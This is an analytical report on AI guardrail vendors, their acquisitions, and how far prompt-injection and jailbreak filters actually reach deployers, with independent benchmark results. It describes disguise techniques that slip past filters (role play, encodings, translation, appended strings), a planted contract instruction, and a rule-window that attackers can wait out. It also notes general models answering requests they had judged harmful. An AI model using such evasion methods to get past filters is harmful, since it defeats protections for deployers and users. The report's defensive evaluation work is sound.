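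Snowflake's investment arm took part in the funding round, and the announcement quotes Snowflake's security chief praising Gray Swan. Because Snowflake gains if Gray Swan does well, this praise is weaker evidence than praise from an ordinary customer would be. The investment also gives Snowflake a reason to promote the integration.

As Snowflake's partner, Gray Swan has less power than Cisco, which owns AI Defense and can rebuild its own products around it. Snowflake can offer Gray Swan's filter beside a competitor's or replace it. But Gray Swan can sign similar agreements with other platforms and keep testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which might be more reluctant to show unreleased models to a tester owned by a competitor.

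### Available, bought and switched on

Only Gray Swan has published how many customers buy its own products. The larger figures given for the other companies do not count such customers.

| Company | Route to deployers | Price or funding | Published reach | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco bought it in 2024 | Undisclosed | None for AI Defense | |
| Lakera | Check Point announced the purchase in September 2025 | Undisclosed; press estimate of $300 million | Over 100,000 organisations | Everyone Check Point protects, with any product |
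| Haize Labs | Beacon bought it in September 2026 | Undisclosed | Over 22,000 businesses and institutions | Customers of Beacon's 45 companies |
| Gray Swan | Independent; works with Snowflake | $40 million raised in May 2026 | Over 20 customers | Gray Swan's own customers, including frontier labs |

An acquired company's filter becomes available to the buyer's customers as soon as the two companies combine their price lists. It does not protect those customers until they have paid for it (unless their contract already includes it), routed at least one application's traffic through it, and allowed it to block messages.

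Suppose a vendor has 100,000 customers. If 10% buy the filter, half of those connect an application to it, and half of those turn on blocking, the filter stops attacks at 2,500 organisations. These percentages are invented, and no vendor has published the real ones. Even those 2,500 organisations might each have connected one chatbot and left ten other applications unprotected.

Default settings have a large effect on the last two steps, because many customers never change them. A vendor that switched its filter on for everyone would reach far more deployers than it could through a sales campaign. But the filter would also interrupt harmless requests at companies that hadn't asked for it, and those companies would complain to the vendor. Neither Cisco nor Check Point appears to have announced that existing firewall customers get AI filtering automatically.

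Check Point's filter defaults to its strictest setting, but the company advises customers to begin without blocking. If a customer never turns blocking on, the filter records attacks but lets them through. That customer would look the same in a vendor's sales figures as one whose filter blocks attacks.

Bundling can even make this problem worse. A company that received a filter as one item in a three-year security contract may have less reason to finish setting it up, and fewer staff who care about the result, than one that chose a filter after its chatbot embarrassed it. The existing contract mainly makes the filter easier to buy, while inspection inside the network makes it easier to connect. Before turning on blocking, the customer still has to decide how many false alarms it will accept.

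### Open research after the sales

Cisco continued to publish after the purchase, including the test of DeepSeek's R1 and the long paper by Swanda and colleagues on how Cisco keeps its filters up to date. In October 2026 it released Quarry, a language for writing rules that detect attacks on AI agents. Anyone may use and modify Quarry under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Quarry addresses a weakness of filters that judge one message at a time. Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks Hidden in Harmless Steps*, describes its targets as attacks visible only across a sequence of harmless actions. An agent may have good reason to read a file of passwords or contact an outside website, but one rule raises an alarm if it contacts the website within four steps of reading the file, according to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*.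 Rules can also use machine-learning classifiers, for instance to find instructions hidden in an image.

This approach follows Snort, an older system in which network defenders write and share rules for recognising intrusions. Shared rules let a small company use what a larger one has learned. Attackers can also read the rules, see that the window is four steps long, and wait until it has passed. A deployer can lengthen the window, but this causes more false alarms.

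Goodtech credits Quarry to Cisco's security research teams in general, so it isn't clear how much former Robust Intelligence staff contributed. An open benchmark that Cisco released on 2 December 2026 has a closer link to the startup through Amin Karbasi, who co-wrote the paper on TAP, Robust Intelligence's automated jailbreaking method. In *Sec-ACE*, Yang and Karbasi (2026) present the benchmark as a test of how well AI agents carry out security work such as analysing threats, exploiting weaknesses and repairing them. That subject is different from jailbreaks and closer to Cisco's main business, in which AI is both a tool for defending networks and something to defend.

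The AI Defense team's website lists 11 open-source projects, most of them scanners that check, for example, the add-on skills people install in agents and the servers through which agents reach outside tools. Two of the 11 mainly help customers connect to or install the paid product. Cisco has also given CodeGuard, a set of rules for writing secure code with AI, to an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, and promised that its engineers would keep contributing. The list doesn't include the models that make AI Defense's filtering decisions or the program that attacks customers' systems. TAP, which Robust Intelligence published in full while it was a startup, was much closer to the product the company was selling.

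Lakera's record since its sale is shorter. Check Point promised to build a global centre for AI security around the company, and Ynetnews reported that Lakera's Zurich office would house it and work alongside Check Point's development centre in Tel Aviv. Lakera released its b3 benchmark in October 2025, a month after the sale was announced. Most of the work must have been done before the announcement, so b3 is weak evidence of what Check Point allows its researchers to publish.

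Haize Labs has belonged to Beacon for less than three months, so it is too soon to judge whether it will keep publishing. As a startup, it had a commercial reason to publish work such as its Verdict library, because papers and free software brought it to buyers' attention. An internal group with 45 captive customers doesn't need that advertising. It might still publish to attract researchers, since Beacon competes with the frontier labs to hire them.

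## Whether selling spread defenses further than publishing did

A defense has spread to a deployer when someone there installs it and keeps it running on live traffic. Free classifiers and free testing tools seem to have reached many more developers than the startups' products have. However, most published statistics only track installation, so they don't show how many of those developers ended up with a working defense.

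### Which figures measure which step

Businesses that look for security advice often get it from people who sell security. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 27% of businesses had sought information from outside security consultants or IT providers, the most common source. Only 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre, a public body that gives free advice. The question covered security in general, but a company that doesn't consult free official guidance is unlikely to find a jailbreak defense in conference proceedings. Sellers therefore have an advantage in making businesses aware of a defense.

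The evidence that free software was installed is mostly download counts. The closest equivalent for the startups' products would be customer counts, but the only one available is Gray Swan's total of more than 20. Surveys and scans of companies' cloud settings can show whether a filter is set up on live systems, but seldom whether it blocks anything.

Evidence about upkeep is the scarcest. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) offers the closest available, with data from the second quarter of 2026 on more than 1,200 organisations whose cloud accounts the company scans. Orca counted 104,390 alerts about flaws in AI software packages for which a fix existed, and customers had left 104,284 of them open. That share, 99.9%, may be inflated, because the count would miss any alert that disappears once the customer installs the fix. Even so, it suggests that companies often install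 AI software and then don't update it. A vendor that hosts its filter avoids this problem because it can update the filter itself.

### Counting downloads of free classifiers

Meta released its first Prompt Guard, a small classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, in July 2024. In September 2026, its Hugging Face page, *Prompt Guard 86M*, showed 4,494,080 downloads. The site's download counts cover only the previous 30 days, according to *Model download statistics*, a thread on its forum. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented an academic classifier for the same purpose, which had 18,276 downloads in a month. Meta's model had about 246 times as many downloads as PIGuard and about 1,000 times as many as Gray Swan's free circuit-breaker model.

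These are counts of requests, and one user can make many. *Models Download Stats* explains that Hugging Face counts every request for a designated file, usually a small settings file, including requests that check the file without downloading it. A program may make such a request each time it loads the model. If 62 companies each had 100 servers that reloaded the classifier every hour, they would produce almost all of Meta's monthly total. The count also misses some users, because a company that copies the model to its own storage doesn't need to contact Hugging Face again. Even the site's all-time totals sometimes fall from one day to the next, as users reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

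Meta's entry contains a few clues about who makes the requests. Users have to apply for access and give their name, affiliation and job title, which should deter the merely curious. The entry also lists about 30 public demonstration apps that use the model, several with names that suggest coursework or personal experiments. Companies with heavy traffic don't usually publish demonstrations, so the list is weak evidence of how much they use the model. All the requests were for the first version of Prompt Guard, although Meta has since released a second.

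Prompt Guard and PIGuard are both free, so price can't explain why Prompt Guard is more popular. Meta put Prompt Guard on Hugging Face in the same week that it released Llama 3.1, one of its main open models, and under the same licence, so developers who came for the model could also find the filter. Prompt Guard's popularity may therefore owe as much to bundling as to publication. Check Point's salespeople offer Lakera's filter to existing firewall customers in much the same way.

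Protect AI, a security company, also gives away a classifier. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses it within LLM Guard, a free toolkit, as its example of a practical off-the-shelf safeguard. Researchers evidently regard it as a standard choice, but that doesn't show how many deployers run it.

Free tools can also reduce the work of connecting a classifier to an application, which is part of what vendors charge for. *Prompt Guard*, a Mozilla.ai documentation page, explains how to call either size of Meta's newer classifier through the free tool any-guardrail.

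### Promptfoo's users

Promptfoo is a free tool that tests the quality of AI applications and their resistance to attacks. It generates attacks suited to each application and can repeat them before each new release. The company behind it was founded in 2024 and had raised $23.4 million by July 2025, according to Arghire's *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million for AI Security Platform*. Investors therefore paid for much of the free tool's development, in the hope that the company would sell a commercial version to large companies.

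In July 2025 Promptfoo said it was used by over 100,000 developers and more than 30 Fortune 500 companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Promptfoo raises $18.4M to build AI security and evaluation platform* (2025). Arghire's report on the same funding round says "nearly 30". In March 2026 Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, reported 350,000 developers to date, 130,000 of them active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, or over 125 companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* covered the same deal but gave 125,000 developers and 30-plus companies, which look like older figures.

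Webster and D'Angelo founded the company, and nobody outside it appears to have checked their numbers. A fourfold rise in large corporate users within eight months is possible, since the use of AI agents was growing fast. But a corporation could be counted as a user because one team tried Promptfoo on a prototype. The 130,000 active developers also include people who use Promptfoo only to compare prompts or check the quality of answers. If just 1% of them ran attack tests, that would be 1,300 people a month, probably at several hundred organisations, which is still well above Gray Swan's customer count.

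OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its testing into Frontier, a platform where companies create and run AI agents. Promptfoo had 23 employees at the time. In *Securing the Future of AI*, Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI and promises to keep the tool open source. Its founders also promised to keep supporting other providers' models. Frontier's customers will not have to buy or install attack testing separately, though OpenAI will supply both the agents and the test.

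### Filters supplied by the cloud provider

Many deployers rent their models through a large cloud provider, which may also offer a filter. A deployer that uses this filter doesn't have to buy a startup's product or install a published defense.

Among the organisations in Orca's sample that used Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several developers, 57.1% had not configured Amazon's own guardrails, so about 43% had. Orca collected the data from production systems, which makes this the best public evidence of how many deployers set up a filter for real use. The evidence is still limited, because a configured guardrail may not cover every application or block anything.

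The sample is also unrepresentative. Orca's customers pay to have their cloud accounts inspected, so they are probably more careful than most companies. On the other hand, an organisation that has left Amazon's guardrails off may be running Lakera Guard or a filter of its own. Orca, which sells security, at one point describes the organisations in the figure as ones that "run agents without guardrails". That goes further than the measurement, because it covers only Amazon's guardrails and some Bedrock users may have no agents.

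Customers have to set up Amazon's guardrails themselves. Orca's figures on encryption suggest that guardrails would reach many more customers if they were on by default. Between 87% and 98% of organisations using the AI services in Orca's study had not set up their own encryption keys. Orca presents this as a weakness, but the providers automatically encrypted these organisations' data with the providers' own keys.

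A default filter would spread in the same way. In Orca's sample, 50.5% of organisations on Microsoft's cloud used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models. Any filter that Microsoft applies there by default reaches every one that doesn't turn it off. Orca doesn't give a rate for Microsoft's or Google's filters to compare with Amazon's.

### What the surveys asked

The British government's survey, which the research company Ipsos carried out between August and December 2025, does not rely on vendors reporting on their own market. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, or about 7% of all businesses. By comparison, 74% of all businesses had a network firewall.

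The share of these businesses with a filter is presumably lower than 24%, because a written rule about what staff may paste into ChatGPT would also count as a security practice. But the group includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet, so the rate among companies running their own AI applications could be considerably higher.

*The Governance Gap* (2026), by the investment firm Georgian, covers companies further along. Georgian surveyed 252 technical decision makers at business software companies in March and April 2026. Only 6% said they had no AI guardrails, but Georgian counts any control on an AI system as a guardrail. The most common was having a person approve actions (75%), followed by running the AI in an isolated environment (56%). Some 40% listed the actions an agent was allowed to take, and 29% enforced written policies automatically.

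Georgian's survey didn't list filters that read prompts and outputs among its answer options, so a customer of Lakera or Gray Swan would have had to choose something else, perhaps monitoring or automatic policy enforcement. Still, the answers suggest that the surveyed companies rely more on approval and isolation than on anything like the startups' filters, even though 28% ranked prompt injection as their greatest worry about agents. In the previous year, 14% had experienced a prompt injection or jailbreak.

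Check Point, which owns Lakera, surveyed organisations about their web application firewalls. Only 22% considered them effective against prompt injection, and 71% reported more false positives, according to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*. Check Point sells an AI filter as an upgrade to such firewalls, so it had a commercial reason to publish these results. None of these surveys appears to give the share of organisations using each supplier's filter, which is needed to compare selling with publishing.

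### Free, sold and supplied with a platform

| Kind of work | Free to download | Sold by the startups | Supplied by a lab or cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4,482 downloads of the circuit-breaker model in a month | No customer count for Cygnet, which seems to have lapsed | No lab has confirmed using circuit breakers |
| Prompt-injection classifiers | 4,494,080 downloads of Prompt Guard and 18,276 of PIGuard in a month | Over 20 Gray Swan customers, for all products | About 43% of Bedrock users in Orca's sample had configured guardrails |
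| Attack testing | 130,000 developers a month using Promptfoo, for any purpose | The same Gray Swan customers | Promptfoo's technology, to be built into OpenAI's Frontier |

The numbers in each row have different units, so their ratios are meaningless. Customer counts also don't measure traffic. A bank whose chatbot handles five million messages a month counts as one customer, while a thousand hobbyists who each send 100 messages could produce far more downloads but would generate only 100,000 messages. Gray Swan's few customers could therefore account for more protected conversations than thousands of small projects.

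For retraining, neither route seems to have worked. Researchers took up the published method, but most deployers can't retrain the models they rent.

Free and paid classifiers both depend on published research, so the contest between them is partly artificial. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier all adapt DeBERTa, a family of small language models that Microsoft researchers published. Cisco's filter also draws on new papers, so selling it spreads freely published research. The free classifiers aren't especially academic either, since Meta and Protect AI are companies and PIGuard, the academic one, has a tiny fraction of the downloads of Meta's Prompt Guard.

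### What a seller adds

A free classifier can be useless to the company that downloads it. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven of them on contracts in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. All three work at Ivo, whose AI reviews contracts. The other side in a negotiation writes many of those contracts and could plant an instruction that makes the AI overlook an unfavourable clause. The researchers ran each classifier on 683 of Ivo's contracts and 510 public ones, then planted attacks in some of them.

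At the publishers' recommended settings, Meta's first Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 17.4% of the company's contracts. Protect AI's first classifier wrongly flagged 0.6%, but its second version flagged 60.6%. The smallest Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but it couldn't tell contracts with planted attacks from clean ones. None of the eleven beat a list of five simple text patterns on both detection and false alarms, and the researchers judged none of them usable.

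Contracts are a hard test for these classifiers because they are long and contain many legitimate instructions. Most of the classifiers read text in pieces of about 400 words, and Heimann and colleagues counted a contract as flagged if any piece was. The chance of a false alarm therefore rises with the length of the contract, as it does with the number of checks on an agent. A company that discovers these false alarms after installing a classifier will probably switch it off, but Hugging Face will still count the download.

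A vendor's engineers could help such a customer adjust the threshold or exclude certain text. Meta's licence, by contrast, provides Prompt Guard without a warranty and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. OpenAI also promises that Frontier will help companies document their tests and meet compliance requirements, which gives them another reason to pay. A model downloaded from Hugging Face doesn't come with records for an auditor or a person to call after an attack.

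How much this is worth depends on the contract and the customer. A vendor may limit its liability for failures, and only 15% of British businesses review the security risks that their immediate suppliers pose. Heimann and colleagues didn't test the startups' paid filters, so their results don't show that paying would have solved the problem.

The researchers instead wrote instructions for general-purpose models. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku 4.5 screened each contract, and the stronger Opus 4.8 checked anything Haiku flagged. On the company's contracts, this combination caught 90% of the attacks that the free classifiers were meant to catch and raised no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything. The paper includes the instructions, so other deployers can copy the method and pay only for the models. This weakens the case for buying a specialised filter, at least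 for documents that can wait a few seconds.

Kolter, who has a stake in the question as a co-founder of Gray Swan, has made a different argument for specialist vendors. In 2025 an interviewer suggested that the labs would crush such companies by making their models better at following each customer's wishes. Kolter agreed that the labs would improve but said that this wasn't their main priority, and that customers might not want to depend on one company for everything. Amazon's guardrails are some evidence for this argument, because more than half of the organisations Orca measured don't use them, even though Amazon is already their cloud provider.

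### One change for every user

Publishing a defense can protect more companies than selling it. If a frontier lab reads a paper and uses its method to harden a model, the lab maintains the defense, and every company renting the model benefits without having to know about it. If 10,000 companies rent the model, a startup that sells a filter to 1% of them protects 100, while a successful change to the model protects all 10,000.

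Kolter said in an interview with Latent Space that because so many people use the same few models, a weakness in a popular agent exposes all of them at once. For the same reason, a fix by the lab is unusually valuable.

It is hard to show that a defense has spread, because labs seldom say which outside research their safeguards draw on. xAI listed circuit breakers as something it might use, then removed them. Anthropic has a safeguard it calls probes, and the circuit-breakers paper had tested probes in 2024. But researchers had already used probes to study neural networks for years, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the paper led to Anthropic's safeguard.

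Kolter says labs prefer to do their own hardening. Such labs have good reason to read the published research but little to gain from announcing which ideas they took. Publishing may therefore have protected more people than all the startups' sales combined, but the public record isn't enough to confirm it.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is the clearest documented case of a frontier lab taking in outside work, but it doesn't clearly favor either selling or publishing. Developers adopted the tool because it was free. OpenAI could have used the open-source code without paying, but it bought the company and hired the team, and the sale will now put the tool into a platform.

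### Why testing methods travelled further

Attack testing has probably spread further than any of the defenses, at least among frontier labs, which hire Gray Swan for it but harden their models themselves. In the Latent Space interview, Fredrikson said the labs also run their own attacks but come to Gray Swan for its community of human attackers and its specially trained attack models. An outsider can supply both without access to the model's weights.

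The evidence for deployers is less clear. Prompt Guard's 4.5 million monthly requests might come from more organisations than Promptfoo's 130,000 monthly developers do, or from far fewer. But Promptfoo's figure is at least a count of the people who used the tool in a given month.

Testing is also easier to adopt. A developer can test an application on a laptop before launch, without the approval of whoever runs the live service. A false alarm in a test takes up some of the developer's time, whereas a filter's false alarm interrupts a customer. A test also doesn't have to keep running, so it can spread widely without passing the last two steps, live traffic and upkeep, at which many filters probably fail. Its reach is a poor measure of protection, though, because a test protects nobody until someone fixes the problems it finds.

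Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson helped develop both the GCG attack and circuit breakers, which allows a rough comparison. Robust Intelligence, a competitor of theirs, used GCG in the testing it sold to deployers, while circuit breakers have no publicly known deployer.

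## What vendors claim about robustness and what independent tests found

Vendors advertise that their filters work for deployers, but outsiders have been able to check few of these claims. The fullest independent tests come from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and they cover only one product from the four companies, Lakera Guard.

### The claims

The most precise claim came from Check Point, which said when it announced its purchase of Lakera on 16 September 2025 that Lakera's platform detected more than 98% of attacks, with false positives below 0.5% and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds. Check Point didn't name a test, so readers can't tell which attacks Lakera used, how strict the filter's settings were, or whose harmless requests it let through. Each of these could change the result a great deal. Outsiders can't reproduce the figures and can only run a different test to compare.

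Gray Swan advertises Cygnal on its website, in undated text, as having the "highest block rate, lowest false positive rate, and lowest latency on the market", but gives no figures. To confirm the claim, someone would have to run every competing filter on the same prompts and find that Cygnal had both the best detection and the fewest false alarms. On the same page, the company promises "ironclad protection", without the caveat it had attached to Cygnet.

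Cisco's long paper on its filters gives no detection rate, and nobody could check Haize Labs' promise to find every way a model can fail.

### A day of traffic at the claimed rates

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are attacks. A filter with a 98% detection rate and a 0.5% false positive rate catches 980 attacks and misses 20. It also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in six is an attack. At one minute per flag, reviewing a day's flags would take a person about 100 hours.

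The share of flags that are real attacks falls as attacks get rarer. With 100 attacks a day, the same filter would catch 98 and still raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only one flag in 52 would be real.

The filter's 2% miss rate also matters more if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of passing, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 35 attempts and an 87% chance after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

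A fairly small test could support the claimed rates. If a filter catches all of 150 randomly chosen attacks, a tester can be 95% confident that it detects more than 98% of attacks of that kind. To show with the same confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.5%, the tester needs about 600 harmless requests with no false alarms. Finding prompts that resemble a customer's traffic is much harder than running this many.

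### BELLS, the 2025 benchmark

CeSIA's first large test of commercial filters appeared in July 2025. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) described BELLS, a benchmark they had run that January and February. They classified prompts as harmless, borderline or harmful, and by whether the request was stated plainly or disguised with a jailbreak.

The plain set had 990 prompts, 330 at each level of harm. The harmful ones covered 11 categories, including hacking, fraud and weapons of mass destruction, with 30 prompts in each. The researchers then made more than 5,000 disguised versions of these prompts. Of the harmful disguised prompts, 3,557 wrapped the request in a story or a role for the model to play, and 548 changed only the form of the text, for example by spelling it backwards. Another 60 came from the automated attack PAIR.

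They tested five specialised products. Lakera Guard was the only one that wasn't open source. The others were NVIDIA's NeMo, Protect AI's LLM Guard, WhyLabs' LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. For comparison, they also gave each prompt to six general-purpose language models, with an instruction to answer 1 if it was harmful and 0 if it was benign. They combined the results into one score:

```
BELLS score = ¼ · D_disguised + ¼ · D_plain + ½ · (1 − F)
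```

D is the detection rate on harmful prompts, disguised or plain, and F is the false-positive rate on plain harmless prompts. Lakera Guard's score is 0.25 × 0.778 + 0.25 × 0.665 + 0.5 × 0.899 = 0.810. A filter that blocks either everything or nothing scores 0.5.

| System | Disguised harmful prompts caught (%) | Plain harmful prompts caught (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
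| GPT-4 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 1.5 | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 89.0 | 84.0 | 7.2 | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6 | 78.6 | 6.2 | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.7 | 11.5 | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5 | 76.4 | 0.7 | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 64.4 | 87.0 | 10.6 | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 79.5 | 86.2 | 18.9 | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8 | 66.5 | 10.1 | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 54.9 | 23.6 | 6.3 | 0.665 |
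| Prompt Guard | 54.5 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 0.646 |

The original table seems to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped, and the version above corrects this. The results for the 11 categories of plain prompts average 66.5% for Lakera Guard, but the original table lists that figure as Lakera Guard's detection rate on disguised prompts.

All six general models ranked above all five products. The best product, NeMo, was OpenAI's general model GPT-3.5 with more elaborate instructions. The paper's title refers to the "bitter lesson", an observation among AI researchers that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones.

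The evidence on Lakera Guard is weaker than the ranking suggests. Its score had a margin of error of 0.034, so its range overlaps with those of DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large, and it caught more disguised prompts than either of them. GPT-4 was clearly better, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used it to help label the prompts. That advantage can't explain the results of the other general models.

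Lakera Guard's main weakness was plain harmful requests, where all six general models beat it. Each of the six caught all 30 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Lakera Guard caught 19. Lakera Guard did better than all six on requests about expert advice and government decisions. Every system missed more than half of the expert-advice prompts, so it may be debatable whether those prompts are harmful.

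LLM Guard caught 79.9% of disguised harmful prompts but almost none of the plain ones, probably because it had learned to recognize jailbreaks rather than harmful requests. Mariaccia and colleagues found that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard also failed to detect requests hidden by a simple encoding.

General models, by contrast, often answered requests they had classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its own classifications on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. A deployer could therefore gain some protection by having the same model classify each request before answering it, but would have to pay for a second call.

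Lakera Guard flagged 10.1% of harmless prompts in this test, about 20 times the maximum rate that Check Point advertised two months after the paper came out. The company may have improved the product in the meantime.

### BELLS-O, the 2026 benchmark

A second, more careful benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested a later version of Lakera Guard. It compared 33 systems from 17 developers on accuracy, delay and cost. (An earlier conference abstract by Waibl and colleagues counted 28 systems.) The benchmark included no products from Cisco, Gray Swan or Haize Labs. Two commercial filters, which the paper doesn't name, couldn't be reached during the evaluation.

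The researchers also corrected a flaw in their test. In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems. A modified Mistral model had written part of the test, and the small model apparently recognised the style. After the researchers had another model paraphrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. A vendor that trains and tests its filter on attacks written by the same model could inflate its score in the same way without noticing.

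BELLS-O separates four tasks that the first benchmark partly combined. The table gives detection and false-positive rates, in per cent, for Lakera Guard and some of the strongest alternatives. Qwen3Guard is a free filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, PIGuard is the free academic classifier for prompt injections, and gpt-oss-120b is a general model from OpenAI with downloadable weights. A dash means the researchers didn't test the system on that task.

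| | Lakera Guard | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PIGuard | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 89.6 / 20.3 | 94.9 / 0.0 | – | 93.5 / 0.3 |
| Harmful answers | 93.9 / 14.0 | 95.8 / 0.0 | – | 94.6 / 0.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 95.3 / 81.9 | – | 72.7 / 58.5 | 88.2 / 14.7 |
| Prompt injections | 95.6 / 14.4 | – | 92.1 / 0.3 | 69.2 / 2.6 |
| Delay per prompt (seconds) | 0.21 | 0.13–0.19 | 0.21 | 0.72–2.46 |
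| Cost per 1,000 prompts | Free tier | $0.09–0.13 | $0.02–0.07 | $0.06–0.14 |

At detecting harmful requests and answers, the best specialised filters matched the best general models and were about five times as fast. This partly reverses the 2025 finding, and Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that the bitter lesson is "not that obvious". The best specialised filters on these two tasks were open models, and Lakera Guard wasn't among the leaders on either.

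The most damaging result for Lakera Guard is the 20.3% in the first row. It flagged about 61 of 300 harmless, everyday requests that the researchers had chosen to be unambiguous. The next-worst of the 24 systems on this task flagged 2.3%. Qwen3Guard flagged none, but that doesn't prove its false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, because a filter with a true rate of up to 1.3% could plausibly do the same on 300 requests.

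Lakera Guard detected more jailbreaks than any other system tested, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style. A detection rate alone doesn't show these false alarms. For most of the styles used to disguise requests, the researchers applied the same style to 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.

| Disguise | Harmful requests flagged (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) |
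|---|---|---|
| Request placed inside a data format or mock policy | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Role play, false authority or a fictional scene | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Request hidden among ordinary questions | 91.6 | 49.0 |
| Letters drawn as pictures made of text | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| Translation into a less common language | 83.2 | 20.2 |
| Meaningless string added at the end | 92.4 | 8.0 |

In the first row, Lakera Guard flagged everything, so its verdicts did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They didn't for letters drawn as pictures either, since it flagged both kinds of request equally often. No system that the researchers considered practical to deploy handled that disguise reliably. In the last row, Lakera Guard did distinguish between harmful and harmless requests. All but two of the figures in the middle column are above 90% or close to it, and a vendor could quote them as detection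 rates, but a buyer would learn little from them without the column beside it.

General models raised far fewer false alarms when screening for jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests, with a delay of 1.25 seconds. It cost about a dollar per 1,000 prompts, or $1,000 a day for the service with a million requests. Newer models weren't better at catching jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4%, though it also raised fewer false alarms (12.5%).

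Prompt injection is the task closest to what Lakera sells, and Lakera Guard and PIGuard did much better on it than every general model. Their detection rates didn't differ by a statistically significant amount, but Lakera Guard raised about 48 times as many false alarms as PIGuard. The results below apply these rates to the service with a million requests and 1,000 attacks a day.

| | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are attacks |
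|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point's claim for Lakera | 980 | 20 | 4,995 | 1 in 6 |
| Lakera Guard in BELLS-O | 956 | 44 | 143,856 | 1 in 151 |
| PIGuard in BELLS-O | 921 | 79 | 2,997 | 1 in 4 |

A deployer's own traffic will probably produce different numbers. The injection test used two public datasets from 2023 and 2024, and the developers of either filter may have trained on them or on similar text. One of the datasets mixes English and German and contains many injections that would do little harm if a model followed them. The earlier test of free classifiers on legal contracts is also a reason not to choose PIGuard based on this table.

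The measured delay of 210 milliseconds is more than four times the 50 milliseconds that Check Point advertised, but it includes the time each request took to travel from one American server to Lakera's and back. The two figures are compatible if Check Point counted only the filter's computing time.

### What can be said for the vendors

Lakera Guard's settings explain some of the gap between the claim and the tests. Waibl and colleagues used its default policy, which is probably the strictest, so a customer who chose a more lenient level would see fewer false alarms than BELLS-O found.

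But a more lenient level wouldn't catch more attacks, so if the default was the strictest level and caught 89.6% of the harmful requests, no other level could reach 98% on those prompts. The claim could still be true of other material. On one of the two injection datasets, Lakera Guard caught 99.5% of attacks and flagged 12.8% of harmless prompts, and a more lenient level might conceivably have met both advertised rates. Without knowing which test Lakera used, buyers can't tell whether the claim applies to applications like theirs.

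A product's results can also change over time. Between two BELLS-O runs about six months apart, Lakera Guard's detection of harmful answers rose by 7.8 points, while its false-positive rate on plain requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. Waibl and colleagues think a vendor update is the most likely cause. A lower detection threshold would raise both rates. It would also fit the difference from the 2025 benchmark, in which Lakera Guard caught fewer plain harmful requests and raised half as many false alarms, though the two benchmarks used different prompts. Since a hosted filter can change without notice, vendors should attach a date and a version to their own figures.

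A stronger objection is that detecting harmful content and detecting attacks are different tasks. Someone who asks plainly how to build a bomb isn't attacking the application, and the model behind the filter will usually refuse. An injected instruction is an attack even if it asks for nothing harmful. A company that sells an attack detector can fairly complain about a low score on harmful content. Mariaccia and colleagues answer that deployed filters face both, and that vendors should state what their products are for.

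BELLS-O supports the vendors on this point. The general models it tested received the same short instruction for every task, to say whether a prompt was harmful, and none caught more than 69.2% of the injections. On the dataset with many mild injections, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 caught only 5.0%. The instruction asked about harm rather than injections, and a similar mismatch had affected the injection detectors in 2025. Waibl and colleagues accept that better instructions might narrow the gap.

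The same objection applies to the 81.9% false-positive rate on jailbreaks, since few people write harmless requests as jailbreaks. Some of the test's jailbreaks explicitly tell the model to ignore its safety training, and a security team might well want to be alerted to that even when the underlying request is harmless. People who use a chatbot to write fiction or build games have more reason to object to these false positives, because their ordinary prompts can involve roles and invented scenes. None of this applies to the 61 plain requests, which were not written as jailbreaks.

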